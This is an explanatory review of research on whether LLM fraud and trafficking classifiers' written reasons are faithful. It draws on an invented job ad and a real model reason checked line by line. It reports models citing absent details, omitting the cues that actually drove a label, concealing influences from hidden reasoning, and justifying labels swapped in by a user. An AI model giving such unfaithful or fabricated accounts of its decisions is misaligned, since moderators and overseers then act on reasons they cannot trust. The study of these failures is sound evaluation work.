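# Faithfulness of the written reasons given by LLM fraud and trafficking classifiers

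## What a classifier's reason claims, and four ways it can fail

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text and uses them to produce new text. It can be used as a classifier by giving it a job advertisement, an email or a row of transaction data and asking whether it looks like fraud, phishing (a message that tricks people into giving away passwords or money) or recruitment for human trafficking. Older classifiers typically return a category or a score, but an LLM can also write a few sentences explaining its choice. Those sentences may be clear and sensible but wrong about why the model made that choice. Researchers call a written reason faithful when it names what actually caused the model's choice, and much of the research on such reasons tests whether they are faithful.

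A classifier takes a record as input and outputs a label, which is the class it assigns to the record, and a reason, which is the free text that accompanies the label. Papers also call the reason a rationale, a self-explanation or a natural language explanation.

In *The Trafficker's Pitch*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried this set-up on ads from online job boards, many of them Chinese- or Russian-language boards for work in the United States. Their prompt asks for a label, SAFE or RISKY, and a short reason, both in JSON. One version also lists warning signs that the researchers derived from United Nations guidelines: no named employer and contact only by phone or message, unclear pay, vague duties, and odd screening or unrealistic claims. The model should answer RISKY when an ad shows at least two of these signs.

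A cue is a detail in the record that someone takes as a sign of fraud or trafficking, and an indicator is a cue that appears on a published list, such as those from UN bodies. A prompt that lists indicators gives the model the wording of a good reason in advance. If the model then writes that the ad gives only a phone number, that detail may have influenced the label, or the model may just be repeating the prompt's wording.

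A moderator, fraud analyst or investigator reads the label and the reason together, then decides what to do about the ad, payment or sender. Zhou and colleagues want a person to review every flagged ad before anyone acts on it, partly because false alarms could affect already stigmatized trades such as massage and modelling.

Whether the label is correct is a separate question, and it is hard to answer for trafficking because nobody knows who is behind most ads. Zhou and colleagues therefore scored classifiers against a proxy for the truth, counting an ad as risky if its phone number also appeared on an escort site. Human coders who read a sample found at least one common trafficking indicator in 239 of 250 risky ads and 9 of 170 safe ones. This is decent support for the proxy, though a legitimate business may also reuse its number. A model that sees only the ad can arrive at the right label,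 but it can't cite the phone number match that made the label right, because that match isn't in the ad.

### Plausible, grounded and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, a distinction that later work relies on. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the model's real reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real grounds. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to look further.

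A reason is grounded when every detail it cites is in the record. Anyone who has the record can check this without access to the model and without asking other readers how convincing they find the reason.

None of these standards requires the label to be correct. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can give a wrong answer and still faithfully explain how it got there. Suppose a phishing filter flags a harmless newsletter because it opens with "Dear customer", and gives that as its reason. Although the label is wrong, the reason is faithful, and it helps whoever has to repair the filter. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness tests to leave out correct answers altogether, because they bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done.

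Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its reader reach a goal, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights because they would trust the sensible-looking ones, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. So if fraud analysts catch more fraud when they can see a classifier's reasons, that doesn't show the reasons are faithful.

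Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) raised this worry about LLMs early, in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*. They imagine a model that predicts epilepsy and cites a patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level as its reasons. A physician finds this reassuring, but the model actually relies on the number of days since the last appointment, or on the day of the week. Agarwal and colleagues list finance and law alongside medicine as fields where faithful explanations are essential. They also note that faithfulness can't be checked against ground truth, because no dataset records the true cause of each prediction.

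### One ad, four failures

The following ad is invented, and it will serve as the running example.

> Cleaner wanted. Housing provided. Cash paid weekly. Call Marta, 555-0142.

Suppose a model labels the ad RISKY, and someone reruns the ad many times with one detail changed each time. Removing the line about housing changes the label to SAFE, and so does replacing "Marta" with "Susan". Removing the word "cash" changes neither the label nor the model's confidence. Real models rarely give such clear results, but knowing the causes in this example lets us say exactly what is wrong with each of four reasons the model might give.

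| Failure | Reason for the label RISKY | Are the cited details in the ad? | Did they move the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent detail | "The employer will hold the worker's passport." | No | There is no passport in the ad to take out |
| Overreach | "The employer provides housing so that the worker cannot leave." | Yes, the housing | Yes |
| Omission | "Housing comes with the job, which can make a worker dependent on the employer." | Yes | Yes, but so did the name Marta |
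| Cited cue that did not move the label | "Pay is in cash, which leaves no trace for labour inspectors." | Yes | No |

The passport, which is not in the ad, is the easiest failure to catch by checking the ad, but the most alarming to a moderator who reads only the reason. Overreach, a claim stronger than the cited detail supports, is harder to catch because a moderator who checks the ad will find the housing there and may look no further. Many live-in jobs come with a room, and nothing in the ad indicates why this employer offers one. The two failures can be hard to tell apart. "Locked housing" would be an absent detail, while "housing, and therefore captivity" is a bad inference from a detail that exists.

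Omission is when something influenced the label but the reason does not mention it. A reviewer cannot detect it by reading the ad and the reason. The sentence about dependence on the employer is grounded, measured in tone and true, but it leaves out that the model treats a cleaner's contact called Marta differently from one called Susan, which is what a reviewer would most want to know.

An experienced investigator would probably accept the sentence about cash, since untraceable pay is a reasonable concern. But the model would have flagged the ad regardless of the pay. An analyst who looks into the pay, finds it in order and closes the case has resolved a concern that did not affect the label.

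The reason "Housing is provided and the contact is called Marta" has none of the four failures. It is grounded and, for this imagined model, faithful. It is also the least plausible of the reasons, and a reader would rightly ask why the name matters. A smoother version, "the contact gives only a first name", sounds like a proper indicator and refers to the right word, but it gets the cause wrong, because Susan is also only a first name.

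A reason can be both ungrounded and faithful. If a model writes its reason before its label, it may invent the passport and then choose RISKY because of it. The reason then misdescribes the ad but correctly states why the model chose the label. The failures also occur together in practice. The sentence about cash, for example, cites a detail that did not affect the label and omits the two that did. Some of the sample reasons that Zhou and colleagues print appear to have these faults.

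### What a plausibility score measures

Developers do evaluate the reasons their systems write, and it is worth looking closely at what they count. Xue, Spero and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPhishGuard*, built a phishing detector out of several copies of the model GPT-4o with different instructions. One reads the body of the email, one the links and one the header data. Each returns a verdict, a confidence score and its reasons. The system then combines the three probabilities into a single score,

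y = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃,

where each p is one component's estimate that the email is phishing and the weights w, which add up to 1, come from a learned rule that sets them afresh for every email. A further component takes the three written explanations and turns them into one plain-language reason for the user.

The detector was 97.89% accurate on about 4,000 emails. Xue and colleagues scored its written reasons on three automatic measures. Perplexity, which measures how predictable the wording is to a language model (lower is more fluent), was 25. Topic coherence, which measures how well the words belong together in meaning, was 0.35. Flesch reading ease, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as sentences and words get shorter, was 41. They also asked one cybersecurity expert to write up a subset of the phishing emails independently, and compared the expert's text with the system's reasons.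 ROUGE-1, the share of the expert's words that also appeared in the system's reason, was 0.59, and similarity in meaning was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match.

These measures all concern plausibility. The Flesch formula uses only words per sentence and syllables per word, so "The ad offers housing" and "The ad offers visas" get the same score, although the ad for a cleaner doesn't mention visas. Perplexity and coherence may even favour a reason that invents a passport, because "passport" is a word one expects in a text about trafficking. The comparison with the expert does reward content, but the expert explained why the emails were phishing, not why the system flagged them.

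In one of the paper's experiments, Xue and colleagues removed the component that rewrites the reasons. Perplexity worsened to 33, reading ease fell to 27 and the overlap with the expert fell to 0.42. That component has no direct influence on detection, so the process that produces the labels stayed the same while the scores for the reasons changed considerably. The scores therefore cannot be measuring how well the reasons describe that process.

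The finished reason could also fail to show what caused the verdict, because the instructions for the rewriting component mention the three explanations but not the weights. If the learned rule relies almost entirely on the links in an email, the reason may still open with the greeting. Xue and colleagues consider it a strength that the system picked up generic greetings such as "Dear Customers" as an additional cue, but they did not test whether the greeting affected any verdict. They acknowledge that their datasets contain no true explanations for comparison and that they ran no user study.

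### Why reading the reason cannot settle it

Reading more carefully would not close this gap. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. A moderator has the ad, the reason and some knowledge of how traffickers recruit, all of which stay the same whether the label depended on the housing, the name or a stray full stop. Herrewijnen and colleagues, whose lead author is affiliated with the Netherlands Police's AI lab, note that a specialist may see through flawed or invented content that persuades a layperson. Expertise therefore helps a reader judge overreach, but not identify what caused the label.

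Experiments with readers support this, though on tasks far from fraud. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, had 99 people judge headline suggestions with various kinds of explanation, some deliberately false. When people rated each response separately, they trusted the false explanations about as much as the rest. The false ones fared worse only when people ranked responses side by side, and a moderator normally sees just one reason per ad.

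Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted it 57.3% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation arguing for it accepted it 66.0% of the time. A different model wrote the explanations, so they could not have reported how the first model reached its answers. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative, though their figures suggest the explanations were slightly informative. Working back from the published rates, acceptance rose from 61% to 75% for right answers and from roughly 53% to 58% for wrong ones. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers to about 47%. All these differences are uncertain because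 each group had only 25 people.

An explanation can also become more plausible while becoming less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to label a text and then edit it just enough to change their own label. They counted an edit as faithful if the label changed, and as human-aligned to the extent that it fell on passages people had marked as evidence. When the prompt made the model name its key evidence first, the edits matched the human markings better but changed the label less often. Asking for better reasons may therefore make them less faithful, although the two measures don't always move in opposite directions, since larger models did better on both. The tasks were film reviews and sentence logic, and the explanations were edits instead of free text, so the finding is only a warning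 for fraud classifiers.

The cause of a label lies in the model's computation, and finding it takes an intervention or a prediction that can fail. Three tools recur in the research:

- A counterfactual is a changed version of the record, such as the cleaner ad without its housing line, which shows whether the label changes.
- An attribution is a number for each word or feature that measures how much it moved the label.
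- Simulatability is how well someone who has read the reason can predict the model's labels on other records.

Tests like these have had mixed results. In question-answering tasks, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the concepts that most affect a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention, and found that some plausible explanations were unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), whose cases include a dilemma about a car and pedestrians, found that a model's explanations help other models predict what it will do. With the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

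Results like these fit the view Jacovi and Goldberg put forward in 2020. They argued that every explanation simplifies, so it will fail to match the model on some input, and anyone looking for a single counterexample will find one. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which model and on which kinds of input. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the same model can give different labels and different reasons for the same record from one run to the next. A fair test of the cleaner ad would therefore run it several times with the housing line and several times without, and compare how often the model labels each version RISKY.

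## How a model comes to write a label and a reason

An LLM writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. A token can therefore depend only on the text before it. When a classifier returns a label and a reason, only the one written first could have influenced the other.

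Write p(label | record) for the probability that the model produces a certain label given the record, and p(reason | record, label) for the probability that it produces a certain reason given both the record and the label. The probability of a particular pair then splits in two ways:

p(label, reason | record) = p(label | record) × p(reason | record, label)

p(label, reason | record) = p(reason | record) × p(label | record, reason)

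Both lines are correct as algebra. As a description of what the program does, only one fits a given prompt, because the model has to finish the first factor before it starts on the second. Every term also depends on the instructions in the prompt, which the formulas leave out. Developers use four arrangements:

| Arrangement | The label depends on | The reason depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Label first, reason after | Record | Record and label |
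| Reason first, label after | Record and reason | Record |
| Hidden reasoning, then label and reason | Record and hidden text | Record, hidden text and label |
| Separate later call for the reason | Record | Whatever the second prompt contains |

Diffusion language models are an exception, since they start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tested three of them on mathematics problems. When the layout reserved a one-token slot for the answer, similar to a field for RISKY or SAFE, all three filled it very early, even though it came after the reasoning on the page.

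### Label first, reason after

Suppose a prompt asks for the label and then the reason, and for the cleaner ad the model gives RISKY a probability of 0.6 and SAFE 0.4. If the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model will write RISKY in about six runs out of ten and go on to mention the housing or the cash. In the other four, it will write SAFE and perhaps describe an ordinary live-in job with regular pay. The ad and the model are the same in every run, but the reasons differ because each one follows a label that has already been written and can only justify that label.

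Models will also justify labels they did not choose. *EVADE* (2025), a study of labelling errors in a sentence-logic task, prompted models to explain each possible label for the same pair of sentences. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) had a model write step-by-step explanations of the correct answers to questions it had answered wrongly. Such an explanation may be good, but it can't describe how the model reached that answer, because the model didn't give it.

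A reason that comes after the label may still be true. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness, where the label depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, the sense used so far. A reason must come before the label to be causally faithful, but it can be explanatorily faithful in either position. For the cleaner ad, a reason that names the housing and Marta would be accurate before or after the label.

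Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models can accurately report what drove a label, because a model writes its explanation through the same process as its prediction and has no access to information about that process. This makes accurate reports less likely but doesn't rule them out. A model that has learned to associate housing with trafficking may use that association for both the label and the reason.

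### Reason first, label after

When the model writes the reason first, the reason can influence the label. But the label also depends directly on the record, so the reason may have no effect on it.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this with five small models on four yes/no tasks: spotting anachronisms, checking logical deductions, judging social behaviour and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, just before it began to reason. They then averaged the activations for examples that ended in "yes" and for those that ended in "no", and took the difference:

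w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The closer a new example's activations were to the direction w, the more likely a "yes" was predicted to be. These predictions were scored by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" example ranks above a random "no" example, where 0.5 is guesswork. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 on three of the tasks and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

An answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it, since sound reasoning about an easy question will usually reach the right answer. So Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed, which suggests the models often didn't need their own reasoning to reach their answers. They could still follow written reasoning, though. When the researchers inserted reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model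 changed more than half its answers on the anachronism task.

In a further experiment, the researchers pushed the activations along w while the model was writing, which often reversed the answer. Sometimes the reasons changed to match. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support the answer it was being pushed towards. In other cases the premises stayed true but the answer didn't follow from them. Because the push continued throughout the text, the experiment shows that an internal leaning can shape the reasons, but not that the leaning fixed the answer before the model wrote its first word.

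Reasoning helped most on logical deduction. Gemma 2 9B, for example, went from 65.4% correct without reasoning to 89.6% with it. The written steps probably contribute more to the answer when a problem needs several of them. Labelling a four-sentence job ad seems closer to spotting an anachronism than to logical deduction, but Cox and colleagues did not test ads.

The same problem arises with tabular data, the usual form of transaction records. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) plotted a model's stated rule and compared it with the model's predictions. In some cases both matched the data, and in others only the predictions did.

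### Hidden reasoning before both

Many recent models write a long passage of reasoning, which the user may not see, before their visible output. Even if the visible output gives the reason before the label, the label may not depend on that reason, because the model may already have chosen RISKY in the earlier passage.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* that text in a model's hidden reasoning can affect its answer. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a one-sentence instruction in the hidden reasoning to leave out an obvious item. The share of lists that included the item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the wording.

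When Hao and colleagues then asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave a reason other than the inserted rationale. They acknowledged a mild rationale in 14% to 71% of cases, and an extreme one, such as hatred of humans, in 1% to 18%. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers appear to have asked even when the item was still in the list. A fraud classifier's visible reason may likewise leave out a consideration that is explicit in the hidden text.

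### A separate later call

Some systems store the label and generate a reason only when an analyst opens the case. The prompt for the reason may contain the record, the label and perhaps the earlier reasoning. It may go to a different model from the one that assigned the label, and the label it contains may differ from the one originally assigned.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested what happens when the second message misstates the model's choice. Fifteen models compared 200 pairs of chatbot responses. The next message calmly stated that the model had preferred the other response and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%.

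These models could see their original choice and their reasons for it. When the first answer contained only the choice, acceptance of the swapped choice rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. DeepSeek-R1 went from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six models still caught nearly every swap. People did worse in a similar test, where 50 participants noticed 9% of the swaps. So a wrong label in the second prompt will often produce a confident justification with some models, but not with all of them.

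Asking the model again isn't an independent check on the label either. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that an earlier prediction left in the conversation strongly affected later ones. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick to an earlier answer presented as its own, but not to one presented as another model's.

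### When judges explain verdicts on near-identical texts

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied label-first reasons in LLM judges, which are models that compare two texts and pick the better one. Their basic prompt resembles a fraud classifier's. It asks for a verdict and then an explanation of two to four sentences, both in JSON. In most of the tests, the two texts were summaries that one LLM had written as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

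Tapwal and colleagues showed five judges 1,000 pairs of summaries and changed only the tags attached to them. They tagged summary 1 as the work of an LLM and summary 2 as the work of an older method, swapped those tags, or used badges that carried no information. Without tags, the judges picked summary 1 in 460 to 550 of the pairs. When it was tagged as the LLM's work, they picked it in 750 to 1,000. The uninformative badges also changed the verdicts, with four judges picking summary 1 in 680 to 1,000 pairs and the fifth picking it in 230.

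These effects are large, but it isn't clear that the judges were following the wording of the tags. With the tags swapped, they still picked summary 1 in 750 to 1,000 cases, although a preference for the word "LLM" should have led them to pick summary 2. When the two summaries were identical, judges called a tie in at least 976 of 1,000 cases despite the different tags.

The explanations changed too. For cases where the verdict was the same with swapped tags as without tags, Tapwal and colleagues measured whether the explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured source or of the other one. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards the favoured source, as did 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's and at most 10% of those from the other three models. They also report that the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are hard to interpret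 because even unrelated texts would typically score around 0.5 on their formula.

In another test, they padded one summary with redundant sentences or gave it a more confident tone, to see whether judges would describe the padding as detail and the confidence as precision. Under the basic prompt, 30% to 55% of explanations used language that fitted the padding, and 48% to 67% used language that fitted the confident tone.

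The effects were much smaller when the judge had to write notes with quoted passages first, then score and rank from those notes alone. That prompt also produced ties in 82% to 94% of untagged comparisons. Ties suit near-identical summaries, but a classifier that must output RISKY or SAFE can't return one. The study used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and reports no confidence intervals, so its exact figures deserve less weight than the general pattern.

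### How wrong content gets in

The prompt is one source of the reasons a model writes. Tapwal and colleagues tried a prompt that told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. They describe it as reasoning before deciding, but the template they print still puts the verdict first. The tags shifted verdicts even more under this prompt than under the basic one, and 48% to 70% of explanations fitted the padding. A list of criteria may therefore give a model more ways to justify a verdict that something irrelevant influenced.

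A list of trafficking indicators could have the same effect. Under Zhou and colleagues' two-sign rule, a model that already leans towards RISKY may be more likely to report a second sign. In the cleaner ad, it might stretch "cash paid weekly" into "unclear pay". This is conjecture, and showing it would require comparing the reasons given for the same ads with and without the list.

A model can also draw its reasons from worked examples in the prompt. Developers often include a few solved cases, each with a label and a reason, and the model may repeat a phrase such as "controls the worker's documents" for an ad that mentions no documents. Research on such examples has mostly measured their effect on the answers. Dhaini and colleagues tested four models on six datasets and found that adding explanations to the examples often improved accuracy on classification tasks, but the effects in mathematics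 were less consistent. Explanations written by a separate LLM did about as well as human ones.

They also replaced each explanation with one from a different example or a different dataset. The models were only partly robust to these swaps, which suggests that the content of the explanations matters as well as their presence. Choosing the examples whose explanations scored highest for faithfulness brought only small average gains, and the explanations that scored highest on one faithfulness measure often did not on the other. None of these experiments measured how often a model copies a false detail from an example into a new reason.

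Explanations of the record being classified seem to help less. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) gave classifiers explanations that other LLMs had written for each input. In most cases the explanations did not help the LLM classifiers, but they did improve smaller language models trained on them.

A model can also fill gaps in the record with associations from its training. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which models still predicted a text's sentiment after researchers removed every word that expressed it, and answered questions without the information needed to answer them. A model might similarly label a massage ad RISKY because its training data often linked massage with trafficking, and then write about control over workers that the ad never mentions. The general tendency is well supported, but applying it to trafficking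 ads is a guess.

Finally, the model may not have received the same record that the analyst sees. If a program cuts off a long email before the signature, the model may write that the sender gives no company name when the missing signature includes one. If the program pairs an ad with another ad's label before a second call, the model may justify the wrong label, as some models did in Wu's experiment. The model's output can also be cut off. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that some models ran out of tokens when they had to reason and fill in a structured format at the same time. How often these problems occur in fraud systems is unknown, but developers can check for them by saving the exact text of every prompt and reply.

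### Asking for a reason changes the label

Adding a reason to a classifier's output may look like adding a caption to a picture, with no effect on the picture itself. But the request is part of the prompt, so it can change the label even when the label comes first. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, compared prompts that asked for a direct answer with prompts that asked for an answer followed by a justification. In symbols, they compared

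p(label | record, "answer") with p(label | record, "answer, then justify").

The model writes its answer before its justification, so any difference in accuracy must come from the instruction. Accuracy improved in 84.62% of 117 combinations of model and test, by 15.57% on average. That average is a relative gain, which exaggerates the effect on hard tests. For example, one model's rise from 1.44% to 2.88% in a mathematics contest counts as a 100% gain. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, typical gains were between 0.1 and 3.2 percentage points, and some models got worse. The prompt also told models to state the answer immediately, so the request for a justification may not account for all of the change.

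Accuracy can also fall when a model has to explain its label. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had four models classify images, first with a label alone and then with increasingly formal explanations. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.1%, or about 15 more errors in the 416 trials per condition. The most formal condition asked for statements in a logical notation, which is much more demanding than writing two sentences about a job ad.

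Whether a model reasons before or after giving its answer can also affect the answer. *Capacity, Not Format* found that on mathematics problems, models lost accuracy when they had to produce JSON before they had finished reasoning, and regained it when they could reason freely first. Models that were more than capable of solving the problems lost little either way. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that a structured reasoning prompt stopped helping when other instructions made the model give its conclusion first. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), judges that first wrote their own criteria gave 16.1% fewer inconsistent verdicts when the same two answers appeared in a different order.

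Writing the reason before the label can make the label more certain without making it more accurate. Siegel and colleagues found that predictions across many models tended to be more confident when the explanation came first, since the model then chooses a label with its own argument already in the context. If an analyst ranks cases by the probability of RISKY, swapping the label and reason fields could change which cases are opened first. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for even a single sentence of explanation moved most models' choices between gambles closer to those of a textbook rational agent.

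If a bank measures the false alarm rate of a label-only classifier and then turns on explanations, it needs to measure the rate again. Faithfulness tests should also use the prompt that analysts will rely on.

Labels can also become more accurate without being based on better evidence. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam, with an irrelevant passage added to some of the questions. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy from 49% to 56% on questions without the passage. Adding the passage lowered accuracy by about twelve percentage points, and asking for an explanation did not detectably reduce that loss. If fraud classifiers behave the same way, asking for a reason might improve the labels overall and still leave the cleaner ad's label dependent on the name Marta.

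## A trafficking classifier's reasons checked line by line

The cleaner ad is invented, but *The Trafficker's Pitch*, by Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, prints two real examples in its appendix, each a job ad with the label and reason that a language model gave it. A reader can check every claim in each reason against the ad. Zhou and colleagues chose the two answers as illustrations and did not test whether the reasons were faithful. Two hand-picked answers can't show how often a model invents details, but they show how hard it can be to tell whether it has invented one.

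### The task, the prompts and the scores

The study aims to spot traffickers while they are still recruiting. As a proxy label, an ad counts as risky if its phone number also appears on an escort site. This gave 2,816 distinct risky ads and 83,025 safe ones.

"Safe" here means only that nobody found a match. A similar project, Leeds Institute for Data Analytics' *Identifying high risk job advertisements on social media*, treats an ad's outcome as unknown if nobody has linked the ad to exploitation, because exploitation is so hard to rule out. It still uses these ads as negatives when training its classifier, for lack of a better option.

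Zhou and colleagues gave language models two prompts. With the zero-shot prompt, which contains no solved examples, they asked the model to analyse a job posting "for potential signs of human trafficking or forced labor". The few-shot prompt adds solved examples, the two-sign rule and a list of ordinary details that point to SAFE, such as clear pay, taxable employment, specific duties and a company name or website. Both prompts put the label before the reason in the JSON, a text format with named fields, so the reasons are label-first.

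The share of labels that agreed with the phone-number proxy varied widely:

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 42% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 81% | 79% |
| Gemini | 63% | 63% |

Zhou and colleagues write that few-shot prompting consistently gave higher accuracy, but in their own figures it helped only the two Qwen models. The 81% may also be little better than always answering SAFE. That would score 80% on a sample used elsewhere in the study, where 80% of the ads are safe. Zhou and colleagues don't report the mix of ads behind these figures or how many risky ads each model caught. The smallest model may simply have gone from calling nearly everything RISKY to calling nearly everything SAFE, since the few-shot prompt reserves RISKY for ads with strong warning signs.

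The best classifier in the paper, which reached 94% accuracy, writes no reasons for its labels. It combines the votes of several trained models, which take as input a list of 4,096 numbers representing each ad's meaning. None of those numbers corresponds to a cue such as housing or cash. An agency could ask a language model to explain the labels, but that model would not have produced them.

### The reason for the RISKY label

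The ad that the model labelled RISKY is headed "Online Business Marketing - Earn 500–900 Daily". In it, the seller promotes the Freedom Machines Program, asks whether the reader is struggling to find a job, tells their own story as a child of immigrants, and ends with a web link. The model's reason has five bullet points containing ten claims. In the table, "absent" means the printed ad doesn't contain the detail the claim cites, and "stretched" means the detail is there but doesn't support the conclusion.

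| Claim in the reason | Text in the printed ad | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings of $500 to $900 a day | "Earn 500–900 Daily" | Supported, though the ad gives no currency |
| Two hours of work a day | None | Absent |
| No technical knowledge required | None | Absent |
| Emphasis on financial freedom | "Discover Financial Freedom" | Supported |
| No résumé or work experience required | The ad mentions neither | Supported if it means the ad sets no such condition, absent if it means the ad promises this |
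| These are common tactics in trafficking and forced labour recruitment | "are you struggling to find a job?" | Stretched |
| A "small investment in yourself" | None | Absent |
| "Only accepting 120 passionate people" | None, though the ad calls the programme exclusive | Absent |
| "Time to act is now" | "CLICK HERE NOW" | Quotation absent, urgency supported |
| No details of the work, employment type or location | A mention of online marketing, but no duties, terms or place | Supported |

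In its reason, the model cites five details that are missing from the ad as printed, three of them in quotation marks. The investment matters most, because the model treats it as a sign of upfront fees. A moderator who trusted the reason would believe the advertiser was asking applicants for money.

The label can be justified without any of the five. The ad shows two of the warning signs in the few-shot rule, vague duties and unrealistic claims. The other two seem not to apply, since the ad states a pay figure and gives a website. So the model could have written a short, fully grounded reason for the same label.

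### Did the model invent the details, or did someone shorten the ad?

Either the model made up the five details, or it read a longer ad than the one in the appendix.

Ads of this type resemble one another, but the resemblance doesn't help determine whether the model invented the two-hour day or the full version of this ad promised one. Truth in Advertising's *Michele Oneil/Legacy Builders*, a warning about a money-making offer on TikTok, describes a seller who claims to earn large sums online while "only working two hours a day". A model that has learned from many such pitches might add the two hours by itself. But if sellers often promise a two-hour day, the full ad may well have promised one too.

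The number 120 is stronger evidence. Limiting places is a common sales tactic, but 120 passionate people is an oddly specific limit for a model to invent, and the quotation marks suggest that it was copying, though models can also invent quotations. The printed ad also introduces a programme but never describes it, and the description is where one would expect to find the hours, skills and cost. The reason for the SAFE label, examined below, cites no absent details. If the same model wrote both reasons, which the appendix leaves unclear, it would be surprising for it to invent five details in one and none in the other.

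The printed ad also has no phone number, although the appendix presents it as a risky post and the proxy can only label an ad risky if it has a phone number to match. Someone may have cut the part of the ad that contained the number, or the dataset may store the number in a separate field. "Risky" may also refer only to the model's answer, in which case an ad with no number would count as safe and the model's label would count as an error.

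However, nothing in the printed ad marks a cut, and the SAFE ad still ends with stray punctuation, as if pasted straight from a data file. A model with web access might have found the phrases on the linked page, although Zhou and colleagues describe no such set-up. A shortened ad seems the more likely explanation, but not by enough to rule out that the model invented the phrases.

The exact text that the researchers sent to the model would settle the matter, and it may be in their public dataset. Zhou, Peng and Ferrara (2024), in *Tracing the Unseen*, describe an earlier collection of 258,619 ads and link to the same GitHub repository as the 2026 paper. They saved a copy of every web page before extracting its text, so a complete version of an ad could survive after the job board deletes it. But that collection covers eight Chinese-language boards, and this ad is in English and carries the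 tag "[RU]", which probably marks a Russian-language board that the team added later. Web searches for the ad's wording turn up no other copy. Even the ad's row in the dataset might leave some doubt, because a program can shorten or clean the text before sending it to the model.

Until someone makes that comparison, the ad can't serve as an example of a model inventing evidence or of a model giving a well-grounded reason.

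### From a get-rich scheme to trafficking

The RISKY reason has one fault that doesn't depend on the missing text. The model writes that talk of financial freedom and not requiring a résumé can attract people desperate for work, and that this is a common strategy in trafficking and forced labour recruitment.

Traffickers use fake job offers to recruit people. *Investigating Human Trafficking Recruitment Online* draws on observation, interviews and case analysis to describe the tactics they use in fraudulent job offers on social media. There are therefore some grounds for a model to treat a dubious job offer as a possible trafficking risk.

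But this ad seems to offer a product, not a job. It doesn't mention an employer, workplace, journey or housing. Its title includes the abbreviations MRR and PLR, which probably stand for master resale rights and private label rights, two kinds of licence for reselling digital products such as online courses. The obvious danger is that the reader will pay for something worthless. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has advice on wealth-building ads that fits this one well and isn't about trafficking. It tells people to be sceptical of get-rich-quick claims and not to let anyone pressure them into buying immediately.

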